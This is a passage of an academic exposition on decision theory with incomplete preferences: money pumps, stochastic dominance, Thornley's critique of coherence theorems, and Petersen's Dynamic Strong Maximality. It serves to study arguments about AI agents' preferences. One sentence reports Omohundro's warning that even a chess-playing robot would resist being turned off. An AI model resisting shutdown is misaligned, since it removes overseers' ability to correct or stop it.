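The agent with the flats strictly prefers a toss between A and B to C, although it prefers neither A nor B to C. Lederman (2023) objects to this pattern in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Under his Negative Dominance principle, an agent should strictly prefer one lottery to another only if it strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

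In his example, a consumer can toss a coin that will bring her either four more apples and two fewer oranges, or four more oranges and two fewer apples. She has a gap between each result and the fruit she already has. On average, the toss gains her one apple and one orange, which she would certainly prefer to gaining nothing, so if she goes by the averages, she prefers the toss. Lederman objects that she will take home one of the two results, not the lottery, and she doesn't prefer either result to what she has.

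For agents with complete preferences, the principle is uncontroversial. If such an agent doesn't prefer any outcome of one lottery to any outcome of another, it ranks every outcome of the second at least as high as every outcome of the first, so preferring the first lottery would be absurd. Lederman thinks the principle is just as plausible when preferences have gaps.

Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when an agent has gaps across a rich enough range of outcomes. Every multi-utility representation of the kind Dubra and colleagues studied satisfies independence, so any that has such gaps violates Negative Dominance. Lederman would give up independence, and he constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and a weaker form of independence.

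Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject Negative Dominance. They imagine someone choosing between two offers of pay and vacation:

| Offer | Salary | Vacation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $160,000 | 35 days |
| Mystery, if heads | $100,000 | 55 days |
| Mystery, if tails | $200,000 | 5 days |

The mystery offer averages $150,000 and 30 days of vacation. If each extra dollar and each extra day always matters equally to her, the plain offer is better in expectation for both pay and vacation. It seems reasonable for her to prefer it, even if she has a gap between the plain offer and each possible result of the mystery offer. Francis and Gustafsson argue that if she follows Negative Dominance, she cares about the overall ranking of the results for its own sake, rather than about the pay and vacation it is supposed to reflect.

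In the dispute over cyclic preferences, Gustafsson judged choices by the preferences themselves, while Thoma appealed to the more basic desires behind them. But here Gustafsson and Francis appeal to the considerations behind a preference, whereas Negative Dominance depends only on the preferences themselves.

Repeating Lederman's lottery makes his principle, Negative Dominance, look less attractive. Suppose the consumer could toss the coin 100 times. She would end up with more apples and more oranges if the coin landed heads between 34 and 66 times, which has a probability of about 99.9%. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer all 100 tosses together to what she has, since many of the possible results are better. But if she considers the tosses one at a time, it forbids her to prefer any of them. This doesn't settle what she should do if there is only one toss, since she is then certain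 to lose some of one fruit.

### Small improvements and a coin toss

Francis and Gustafsson mainly argue against a different principle, Statewise Maximality. Suppose one gamble gives an agent A if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, and a second gives it B+ = (4, 10) on heads and A+ on tails. However the coin lands, the agent has a gap between the two outcomes. Under Statewise Maximality, it is therefore permissible for the agent not to prefer the second gamble.

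According to Stochastic Dominance, an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of better outcomes. The second gamble offers a 50% chance of A+ instead of A and a 50% chance of B+ instead of B, so the agent must prefer it to the first. The multi-utility representation gives the same result, since the expected scores rise from (6.5, 5.5) to (7.5, 6.5).

One argument for Statewise Maximality is that the agent knows it won't prefer the second gamble's result once it has seen the coin, and it may defer to its better-informed future self. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference would also rule out indifference in cases where the agent should be indifferent. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, while another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though it knows it won't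 be indifferent afterward.

Another argument is that a choice should help the agent get outcomes it prefers, so it should ignore any state in which it prefers neither outcome. Suppose that exactly one of three equally likely states will occur:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 is better than G2 in state 1, and there is a gap in each of the other states. If the agent ignores the gaps, it prefers G1 to G2. Likewise, it prefers G2 to G3 because of state 2, and G3 to G1 because of state 3. These preferences are cyclic, although the agent's preferences among the flats were acyclic. The multi-utility representation avoids the cycle because all three gambles have the same expected scores, so the agent is indifferent between them.

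Francis and Gustafsson also give a positive argument for Stochastic Dominance. Let D be a flat that is worse than both A and B in every respect. There is no gap between A and D, so it should not matter to the agent whether it gets A on heads and D on tails, or the reverse. The same is true for B and D. Now consider four gambles, again with three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
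|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | A | B | D |
| H2 | D | B | A |
| H3 | B | D | A |
| H4 | B | A | D |

Each step down the table swaps D with either A or B in two of the states and leaves the remaining state unchanged. By the sure-thing principle, the agent can ignore a state in which two gambles give it the same thing. It is therefore indifferent at every step and, by transitivity, between H1 and H4. Both of these gambles yield D in state 3, and they differ only in which of the other states yields A and which yields B. So the agent should not mind swapping A and B between heads and tails either. After that swap, replacing A with A+ and B with B+ makes the gamble better however the coin lands.

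The argument depends on the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence, so it won't persuade someone who rejects independence. Lederman's own theory is compatible with Stochastic Dominance, so Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance can both be true. Francis and Gustafsson's conclusions are also conditional, since they think it is far from clear that rationality permits gaps.

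### In what sense the agent is coherent

An agent with a multi-utility representation satisfies the requirements of expected utility theory apart from completeness. Its strict preferences contain no cycles, even over lotteries, because around a cycle some function in the set would have to rise, never fall, and still end where it started.

The unanimity requirement is essential because, without it, several utility functions can represent intransitive preferences. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, show that preferences that satisfy independence have a more general representation even if they violate transitivity. In a simple case, an agent weakly prefers X to Y if every utility function in at least one coalition ranks X at least as high as Y. Cailloux and Destercke's rule, which requires agreement on two criteria out of three, works this way, and it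 produced the cycle in the first money pump.

Unanimity makes preferences transitive, so an agent that also has inertia is as safe from money pumps as the mug's owner was. Inertia also keeps Bewley's agent from buying and selling bets that together guarantee a loss, as long as its set of probabilities stays the same. For example, if every trade has a positive expected value at a probability of 0.5, so does the total, which means the agent can't lose money in every state, though it may still miss gains.

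Since each accepted trade raises some functions and lowers none, it also raises any weighted sum that gives every function a positive weight. For the flats, the sum of space and quiet goes up with every trade. But the agent isn't maximizing that sum, because if it holds A, whose sum is 12, it will refuse a flat that scores (3, 20), whose sum is 23.

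## Does any theorem show that agents must have complete preferences?

With inertia, the agent with the flats avoids sure losses even though no single utility function represents its preferences. Many writers on AI safety have nevertheless claimed that theorems rule out agents like this, at least if the agents are capable enough. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs their reasoning in three steps:

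1. There are theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it is representable as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

In this argument, a strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley rejects step 1. He reviewed the results people usually cite for it and concluded that none establishes it.

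### What the cited theorems establish

| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion | Any link to dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | Completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, for preferences over lotteries | The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility | No |
| Savage | Similar axioms, for acts whose results depend on unknown facts | The agent's preferences determine its probabilities as well as its utilities | No |
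| Bolker-Jeffrey | Similar axioms, for preferences over propositions | The agent ranks propositions by expected desirability | No |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief | If those beliefs violate the laws of probability, some set of bets guarantees a loss | Yes, but only for beliefs |
| Cox | Conditions on degrees of belief | The beliefs have the structure of probabilities | No |
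| Complete Class Theorem | Complete and transitive preferences over results | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probabilities | Yes |

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem implies that an agent with gaps in its preferences does not maximize expected utility, but not that the agent will lose anything as a result. The same is true of the theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey.

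Dutch book arguments do show that people with inconsistent probabilities can be made to lose money. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance, and dry weather a 60% chance too, will pay $60 for a bet that yields $100 if it rains and $60 for one that yields $100 if it doesn't. She pays $120 and gets back $100 whatever the weather. A related argument covers how people should revise their beliefs when they get new evidence. Both arguments are about beliefs, and someone with consistent probabilities for rain may still have no view about whether a quiet flat is better than a spacious one.

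The Complete Class Theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to what step 1 requires. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop without knowing the weather, and her utilities are:

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 10 | 2 |
| Sorghum | 3 | 8 |
| Barley | 5 | 4 |

If she tosses a coin between wheat and sorghum, her expected utility is 6.5 in a wet year and 5 in a dry one, which is more than barley gives her in either. Barley is therefore dominated. No probability of a wet year makes it her best crop, because the probability would have to be at most 2/7 for barley to match wheat and at least 2/3 for it to match sorghum. If barley instead gave her 7 in a wet year and 6 in a dry one, nothing would dominate it, and it would be her best crop at any probability between 1/3 and 4/7.

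The theorem generalizes this pattern, but its proof treats each policy as a list of utilities, one for each state of the world. A flat boundary then separates the policies the agent could follow from those that would dominate the one it chose, and the slope of the boundary gives the probabilities. Thornley points out that the proof fails at its first step if the agent's preferences are incomplete, because no single utility function supplies the numbers. If the farmer cares about both income and leisure and will not trade one off against the other, we can't assign wheat a single utility such as 10.

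### Omohundro's argument

The claim in step 1 apparently originated with Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that self-improving systems will converge on an architecture drawn from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Omohundro (2008) cited this theory in a paper warning that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful. He believed he had derived the expected utility theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities, without assuming the usual axioms.

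According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness, which led him to confuse acyclicity with transitivity and to treat every transitive relation as a full ranking. Both mistakes are easy to make, because acyclic preferences are transitive and form a full ranking when an agent strictly prefers one option in every pair. Suppose such an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. It must also prefer either X to Z or Z to X. Preferring Z to X would create a cycle, so an agent with acyclic preferences must prefer X to Z.

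An agent with gaps in her preferences can avoid loops without having a full ranking. The person who preferred the lamp to the pen and the pen to the mug, but had a gap between the lamp and the mug, did not have transitive preferences. The agent with the flats does have transitive preferences, but they leave A and B uncompared. Neither agent has a loop for a trader to exploit.

Thornley says that Omohundro also ignored continuity. Omohundro described his argument about choices between lotteries as a simpler variant of one that Green published in 1987. But Green assumed every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom except independence, and said his argument gave independence only qualified support.

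### A pump against gaps

To get completeness from money pumps, we need a pump that works against gaps. The simplest is the pair of swaps that took the agent from A to B to A-, which Gustafsson credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997. If the agent knows about both offers in advance, it can follow three plans:

| Plan | Final flat | Is the result dominated? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A | No |
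| Take B and keep it | B | No |
| Take B, then A- | A- | Yes, by A |

Because this pump is non-forcing, the agent can escape if it has some way of settling choices that its preferences leave open.

An agent with inertia avoids the money pump by keeping A, but it would also keep A if the second offer were A+ instead of A-. Thornley proposes a different policy, under which an agent never chooses an option that it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. This agent may swap A for B, but it then refuses A- because it has turned down A. If the second offer is A+, it can swap A for B and then B for A+.

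The policy permits that route to A+ without requiring it. An agent that keeps A at the first offer has not yet turned anything down, so the policy doesn't tell it to go on. (Sami Petersen later proved that a rule for choosing among whole plans can avoid missed gains of this kind.)

### Why the policy never conflicts with a preference

The agent with cyclic preferences that kept track of what it had given up had to stop at C, although it preferred B. Thornley gives a proof that agents with gaps don't face this problem, provided that they meet three conditions:

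- Their strict preferences are transitive.
- They know in advance which offers they will get.
- They can use backward induction.

Suppose the agent can either take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z, and it goes on. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The agent does not rank both Y and Z strictly below X. If it did, it would have foreseen a worse result and taken X.
2. Suppose the policy now makes it act against a preference. The policy must then forbid one option, say Y, which the agent strictly prefers to the other option, Z.
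3. The policy forbids Y only if the agent strictly prefers X to Y.
4. The agent therefore prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so by transitivity it prefers X to Z.
5. It now ranks both Y and Z below X, which contradicts the first step.

Thornley says the proof is easy to extend to larger decision trees. In those trees, however, the agent must take the policy itself into account when it looks ahead. Suppose it turns down A, then has to choose between keeping B and going on to a choice between A- and B- = (2, 8). Its preferences alone don't rule out going on, because it doesn't rank A- below B. But if it goes on, it will have turned down both A and B, and the policy will forbid both A- and B-. An agent that foresees this will keep B, which doesn't go against its preferences because it prefers neither A- nor B- to B.

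The policy can fail when the conditions about knowledge and foresight don't hold. An agent might turn down A to look at other flats, then find that the only ones left are A- and one that is even worse. The policy forbids both, although it would be sensible to take A-. Thornley defends the conditions by arguing that if an agent lacks knowledge or foresight, we can blame a loss on ignorance or poor reasoning, so the loss need not count against its preferences. This is a good defence if we are asking which preferences are rational, but a weaker one if we are predicting what an agent will do where it can't foresee all its options. Thornley has since said that he is less convinced that such predictions can reasonably assume knowledge of future trades.

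The transitivity condition also matters. In a case that a commenter put to Thornley, the person with a gap between the lamp and the mug must choose between them. If she takes the mug, a trader will offer her the pen for a cent and then the lamp for another cent. She foresees that if she took the mug, she would end up paying two cents for the lamp. She would therefore pay one cent to take the lamp immediately, although she might have taken the mug without the later offers. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but he noted that she doesn't end up with anything she ranks below another available result.

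### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences should not give up A for B in Chang's pump, even if it would then keep B. He starts from the claim that taking B and then A- is irrational, since the agent could have kept A. He holds that if a sequence of choices is irrational and the agent's preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. Otherwise the agent would not have done anything wrong at any moment, and a rule against the sequence could never guide the agent.

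By Decision-Tree Separability, choosing A- over B can't be the mistake, because A is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A-. The mistake must therefore be giving up A. Regret supports the same conclusion, since an agent that ends up with A- has reason to regret giving up A but not declining B. Gustafsson also argues that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will actually do later. So giving up A is a mistake even for an agent that goes on to keep B.

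This gives him a principle of caution: an agent shouldn't give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with a worse version of that option and can't leave it with anything it prefers. The principle protects the agent from Chang's pump, but it makes a forcing pump possible. Let A-- = (8, 0). The trader makes up to four offers and stops once the agent accepts one. An agent that refuses all four keeps A.

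| Offer | Where refusing could lead | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 4: B- | A | Either, because it has a gap |
| 3: B | A or B- | Accepts B, out of caution |
| 2: A-- | B | Either, because it has a gap |
| 1: A- | A-- or B | Accepts A-, out of caution |

The agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer, so it accepts the first and ends up with A-, although it could have kept A. Unlike Chang's pump, this one gives the agent no permissible way to avoid the loss. If small differences in money don't close the gaps in its preferences, Gustafsson can add rounds with larger payments until the loss is ruinous.

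Under Thornley's policy, the agent will never take A-- after refusing A-, or B- after refusing B. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B. A is better than A-, and B is not worse, so the same caution that made the agent accept the offer before now gives it a reason to refuse.

Gustafsson had considered a similar proposal, on which an agent should stick to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He accepts that this would block his argument if rationality required it, but he doesn't see why rationality would. The agent's only reason not to plan on taking B- was that B was better, and at the fourth offer B is no longer available. In a reply to Thornley's post, he added that wanting to avoid money pumps isn't enough reason to adopt the policy, because an agent could also avoid them by completing its preferences.

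Thornley answered that he didn't need to show that the policy is rationally required. Step 3 is a prediction about artificial agents, and it doesn't follow if those agents could avoid dominated strategies in some other way. Gustafsson's argument yields the prediction only if an advanced agent's choices never depend on options it can no longer reach. Thornley finds this doubtful because most people take the past into account when they choose, and an artificial agent might have a better memory than they do. Gustafsson replied that many people may be irrational.

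Thornley has the stronger argument about what agents will actually do. Even if it is irrational to refuse B- because B was once available, an agent might still do so, and it would lose nothing. Gustafsson's argument is much stronger as an account of what rationality requires than as a prediction. Anyone who thinks gaps are rational has to reject one of his premises, and each has some appeal.

He also answers the objection that nobody could form an opinion about every pair of options. On his view, a preference is a disposition to rank two options a certain way if you were to compare them. A pocket calculator has a method for working out any sum, even though it doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers. Completeness likewise requires only a method for ranking any pair of options. But the method must give consistent answers, because an agent that filled the gaps in its preferences differently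 each time could still trade its way from A to A-.

### What counts as a coherence theorem

Thornley's title annoyed some readers, who pointed out that the theorems he discusses are real and clearly related to coherence. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, compared the title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that nobody has shown that the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem always hold.

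Thornley replied that he was using the term "coherence theorem" as others had used it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, for example, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a large family of coherence theorems, and suggests that when behaviour doesn't fit expected utility, we should be able to find a dominated strategy behind it. Thornley added that step 1 is false even if we call the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem a coherence theorem.

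This seems right, and the comparison with voting supports it. Another commenter observed that if someone used Arrow's theorem to argue that elections are bound to go badly, we should ask whether the theorem's assumptions apply to the voting system being used. They don't apply to approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable instead of ranking them.

Rohin Shah, who devised the utility function that fits any policy, offered a small theorem as a counterexample. Suppose we know how much an agent would pay to move from any world to any other, where a negative amount means that someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose also that no series of moves that ends where it began makes the agent pay a positive total. Then if the agent would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, someone would have to pay it to move from Z back to X. Otherwise the three moves would be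 a money pump.

This theorem does derive a substantive conclusion from the absence of money pumps, but as Thornley replied, the conclusion is only that the agent has no cycles. The mug's owner, who wants more than $3 to swap the mug for the pen or the pen for the mug, satisfies Shah's condition, but no ordinary utility function over the goods fits her choices.

### Adding a cycle pump to the Complete Class Theorem

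Yudkowsky replied that we could use money pumps to justify the assumptions of the Complete Class Theorem. The cycle pump would justify transitivity. For completeness, whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap one for the other in whichever direction helped him complete a pump, and an agent with no preference shouldn't object.

Neither half of this argument works as stated. The money pump for cyclic preferences supports only acyclicity. An agent with a gap in its preferences may well object to a swap, because having no preference between two flats doesn't commit it to accepting every exchange of one for the other. Thornley's policy specifies when to object.

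Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated. Without one, he said, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which avoids dominated strategies because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete, unlike those of the agent with the flats.

An agent choosing between the flats can show the behaviour that Yudkowsky wanted to see. Suppose it would take B if it had to choose between A and B, and A- if it had to choose between A- and B. In neither case does it prefer the flat it turns down, so neither choice considered alone is dominated. But no utility function over flats fits both choices, because B would need at least as much utility as A, A would need more than A-, and A- would need at least as much as B. If the two choices came one after the other, an agent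 following Thornley's policy would keep B.

However, suppose the agent knows that a fair coin will decide which of these choices it faces. Its dispositions give it an equal chance of B and A-. If it took A in the first case and B in the second, it would have an equal chance of A and B, which is better by Stochastic Dominance. Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this, because the agent has turned nothing down by the time the coin lands. The agent can avoid this result only by planning for both cases together, as the farmer does for wet and dry years.

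So Yudkowsky is right that avoiding dominated strategies can constrain an agent's choices across different situations. But planning ahead excludes only one of the four possible combinations. The agent may still plan to take A and A-, A and B, or B both times, and it has preferential gaps between these plans. It can therefore avoid a dominated plan without ranking A against B.

### Whether it is harmless to assume completeness

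Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense. He and Thornley also agreed that the Complete Class Theorem supports the claim that an agent with complete and transitive preferences is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. But Shah didn't think it was a serious mistake to leave out the condition that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Anyone who puts a theorem into ordinary English has to omit some of its assumptions, and he thought writers should mention the ones that matter most to their readers. In his view, the assumption that most needed attention was that an AI system would have goals at all.

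Thornley answered that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish. Step 3 says that advanced agents will be representable as expected-utility maximizers, and an agent with gaps in its preferences can't be represented that way. If we have to assume completeness to apply the theorem, the theorem gives us no reason to expect it. This is a decisive objection to the three-step argument, although the omission would be harmless if everyone already agreed that the agents in question had complete preferences.

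Shah also regarded the complaint about completeness as a version of his own earlier point that no coherence argument can show that an agent must have preferences. The two complaints overlap, since each concerns preferences that an agent might lack. But the agent with the flats has clear goals despite its incomplete preferences. It wants more space and more quiet, and will reliably take a flat that offers more of both. Shah thinks there are plausible reasons, independent of coherence arguments, to expect AI systems to have goals, but even if he is right, those systems could still have incomplete preferences.

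## Can an agent with gaps avoid every dominated outcome?

Inertia keeps the agent with the flats from trading down from A to A-, but if one offer changes, it also keeps the agent from trading up to A+. Suppose the agent holds A. A trader offers B for A and, if the agent accepts, then offers A+ for B. The agent doesn't strictly prefer B to A, so it declines the first offer and keeps A. By accepting both trades, it could have had A+, which is larger and quieter than A, so its outcome is dominated.

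In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley calls this a single-sweetening money pump, and the version that ends in A- a single-souring one. The word "pump" fits the first only loosely, since the trader takes nothing from the agent, but the agent still misses a gain. The situation is common enough. For example, someone who would never exchange her spacious flat for a quiet one might still move to the quiet one for six months while builders enlarge her own.

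Wentworth once wrote that an agent with incomplete preferences need not follow a dominated strategy. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argued instead that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. Thornley replied by blaming the "myopic veto rule" they give the agent, which is inertia applied to one trade at a time.

An agent that looks ahead will still miss A+ if it applies inertia to whatever it holds at the time. Once it held B, it would refuse to swap B for A+, because it doesn't strictly prefer A+ to B. It can predict this, so it treats the first offer as a choice between A and B, and it keeps A. So inertia protects an agent with transitive preferences against sure losses but not against missed gains.

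Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposed a rule that protects against both. He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also avoids the sure losses and missed gains that its preferences merely permit.

### Strong acyclicity

Most of Petersen's results need only strong acyclicity, a condition that Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976, and none of them requires transitive preferences. Strong acyclicity means that if an agent weakly prefers X1 to X2, X2 to X3, and so on down to Xn, it does not strictly prefer Xn to X1.

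Strong acyclicity is a stricter condition than ordinary acyclicity. The coffee drinker satisfies ordinary acyclicity but violates strong acyclicity, because she weakly prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three, yet strictly prefers three to one.

The condition is still weaker than transitivity. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, gives the example of a teacher who knows her students' marks only roughly:

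| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as comparable in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and comparable in English, so the teacher ranks her above Bob. Bob and Carol are each clearly better than the other at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. Neither Ann nor Carol is clearly better than the other at either subject, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require ranking Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may draw this conclusion but isn't rationally required to.

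Suzumura proved that an agent's preferences have a completion, meaning an extension that is both complete and transitive, exactly when they are strongly acyclic. The teacher could fill her gap by ranking Ann above Carol, but the coffee drinker couldn't turn her preferences into a consistent ranking without giving up some of them.

### Strong maximality

Bradley pairs this condition with a rule of choice called strong maximality. The agent first eliminates every option that is strictly worse, by its own preferences, than some other option. It then eliminates any option that ties with an eliminated one, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more. It may choose any option that remains.

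Suppose the teacher has one prize to award. Ordinary maximality lets her give it to Ann or Carol, because she ranks nobody above either of them. Strong maximality rules out Bob, because the teacher ranks Ann above him, and Carol, because she ties with Bob, so Ann gets the prize. Bradley prefers this rule on the grounds that when two options tie, an agent's preferences should permit both or neither.

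Without strong acyclicity, strong maximality can rule out every option, as it does for the coffee drinker. Offered all three cups, she eliminates one lump because she prefers three, then two lumps because it ties with one, and then three lumps because it ties with two. Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, strong maximality always leaves the agent something to choose exactly when its preferences are strongly acyclic. When preferences are transitive, as in the flats example, the rule permits the same options as ordinary maximality.

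Petersen proves that, in trees without chance events, an agent with strongly acyclic preferences can avoid every forcing pump by applying strong maximality to each choice, with no need to look ahead. A forcing pump requires a cycle of strict preferences, which strong acyclicity rules out. This doesn't contradict Gustafsson's forcing pump against gaps, because that pump also relies on his principle of caution.

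However, an agent that makes each choice in isolation can swap A for B and then B for A-, because its preferences permit both swaps.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

To prevent this, Petersen applies the rule to whole plans and adds a second clause. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is permissible at a given point in a decision tree just in case:

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that point, and
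- (b) no other plan that satisfies (a) was previously more choiceworthy.

"More choiceworthy" has to mean more than "preferred". Suppose the agent has given up A, now holds B, and is offered A-. Both options satisfy (a), and the agent doesn't prefer B to A-, so preference between the two wouldn't exclude A-. But when A, B and A- were all available, B was permissible and A- was not, because the agent preferred A to A-. B was more choiceworthy in that sense, so clause (b) excludes A-.

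The table compares the rule with two ways of taking offers one at a time. In the last row, the trader makes the second offer only if the agent refuses the first.

| Start | Offers | Inertia | Maximality, one offer at a time | Dynamic Strong Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B for A, then A- for B | A | A, B or A- | A or B |
| A | B for A, then A+ for B | A | A, B or A+ | B or A+ |
| B | A+ for B, then A for B | B | B, A+ or A | B or A+ |

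In the first row, the agent may keep A or swap it for B, but it can't go on to A-. In the second row, it has to swap A for B, even though it doesn't prefer B to A, because keeping A is not permissible when another plan leads to A+. It may then keep B or take A+, since both were permissible from the start.

The agent can stop at B even when A+ is available. It has a gap between B and A+, so B isn't a dominated outcome. The rule only guarantees that the agent won't end up with A.

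In the last row, an agent that considers each offer separately could refuse A+ and then accept A. Dynamic Strong Maximality lets the agent refuse A+, but it must then keep B.

The rule also blocks Gustafsson's four-offer pump. Only A and B are permissible at the start, so the agent refuses the first two offers, A- and A--. It may then accept B. If it doesn't, it refuses B- and keeps A.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

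Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should plan, so Petersen considers three kinds of agent. A naive agent starts on the plan it currently likes and reconsiders at every step. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, and a resolute agent keeps to its original plan.

Petersen proves that, for naive agents in trees without chance events, an acceptable plan stays acceptable as the agent proceeds, and the agent never comes to accept a plan it would have rejected earlier. The agent can therefore reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. He calls this result unsurprising, since clause (b) preserves the agent's original verdicts.

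Sophisticated agents are harder to protect. Backward induction starts by predicting the last choice, which isn't possible if the agent has a gap or a tie there. In 1995, Rabinowicz proposed a "splitting procedure" for such cases, in which the agent solves the whole problem once for each option it might take at the unsettled choice and then compares the solutions. In the single-souring pump, if the agent assumes that it would later keep B, it may choose A or B. If it assumes that it would take A-, it keeps A, so it doesn't end up with A- in either case.

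But Petersen proves that strong maximality with splitting doesn't always prevent dominated outcomes. The person who prefers the lamp to the pen and the pen to the mug, but has a gap between the lamp and the mug, illustrates why. Suppose she can take the mug or go on to choose between the lamp and the pen:

1. At the second choice, she would take the lamp, which she prefers to the pen. There is no gap or tie here, so there is nothing to split.
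2. The first choice is therefore between the mug and the lamp. She has a gap between them, so she may take the mug.
3. She ends up with the mug, although she could have had the pen and strictly prefers it.

She rules out the pen before she can compare it with the mug. Petersen attributes the problem to such local comparisons, together with strong maximality's violation of a condition called Set Expansion. Under that condition, if two options are both permissible, adding options to the menu can't make just one of them impermissible. She may take either the lamp or the mug when they are the only options, but adding the pen makes the mug impermissible while the lamp stays permissible.

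When she uses Dynamic Strong Maximality instead, she considers the full menu, which rules out the mug, and she takes the lamp. Petersen proves that backward induction with this rule and splitting always leads to a strongly maximal outcome in trees without chance events. He gives no separate proof for resolute agents, because an agent that keeps to an undominated plan can't follow a dominated one.

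The results, including those for trees with chance events, are as follows:

| Agent | Without chance events | With chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Protected | Protected if probabilities don't depend on later plans |
| Sophisticated, with strong maximality and splitting | Not always protected | Not always protected |
| Sophisticated, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Protected | Protected |
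| Resolute | Protected | Protected |

These results first appeared in a forum post. Petersen has since listed a paper called *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* as forthcoming in the journal *Theory and Decision*.

### Plans that depend on chance

Suppose the agent holds A and the trader offers B for it. If the agent accepts, the trader tosses a fair coin and then offers A+ for B on heads or A- for B on tails. The agent has five plans:

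| Plan | Expected space | Expected quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 10 | 2 |
| Take B and refuse both later offers | 3 | 9 |
| Take B and accept only A+ | 7 | 6 |
| Take B and accept only A- | 6 | 5 |
| Take B and accept either | 10 | 2 |

Petersen values a plan by averaging what it would yield in each contingency, separately for each of the agent's utility functions. The agent prefers one plan to another only if all the functions agree. Accepting only A- is therefore dominated by accepting only A+. The other four plans are permissible.

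One of the permissible plans can end in A-, although the agent could have kept A for certain. An agent that plans to accept either offer takes a fair gamble between A+ and A-, whose expected scores equal those of A. As with complete preferences, a bad result doesn't mean that the agent chose badly. When chance is involved, Petersen's rule guarantees that the agent's plan is undominated, but the agent may still end up with an outcome it likes less than one it could have had.

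This way of valuing plans uses expected scores, so it conflicts with Lederman's Negative Dominance. Anyone who accepts that principle would want a different test for dominated plans, and the theorems for trees with chance events don't provide one.

### What the theorems assume

The agent's preferences between plans must stay the same as it moves through the tree. If living in B made it stop caring about space, it might later accept a flat it would have rejected at the start. This assumption also excludes people whose preferences change with what they own, such as the mug's owner if endowment-indexed utility describes her correctly.

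For naive agents, Petersen also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For example, a landlord who is good at reading people might be more likely to offer a tenant a flat if he expects her to renovate it. Planning to renovate may then look worthwhile, because it improves her chance of an offer. But once she has the offer, she would rather save the money, so if she is naive, she abandons the plan.

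A tenant with complete preferences would face this problem too, so gaps don't cause it. Petersen's theorem for sophisticated agents covers such cases, but only by restricting the plans those agents consider. A sophisticated tenant foresees that she won't renovate and accepts the lower chance of an offer. Her choices are consistent over time, but a resolute tenant would have a better chance of an offer.

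All the theorems assume a finite tree and an agent that has at least considered every possible offer and how likely it is. In the single-sweetening pump, an agent that had never considered that A+ might come up could reasonably keep A, then regret it on learning that it could have had A+. Petersen blames this on the agent's ignorance rather than its gaps. The agent that adds up the two scores is evidence for his view, because it has no gaps but is indifferent between A and B, so it might also keep A and miss A+.

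Complete preferences would help with one kind of surprise. Suppose the person with the gap between the lamp and the mug has to choose between them and takes the mug. She is then unexpectedly able to swap it for the pen. She prefers the lamp to the pen and the pen to the mug, but the lamp is no longer available, so she ends up with a dominated outcome whether or not she swaps. Someone whose preferences were complete and strongly acyclic would have preferred the lamp to the mug and taken it. But Petersen points out that transitivity is enough to prevent this, and transitive preferences can still have gaps.

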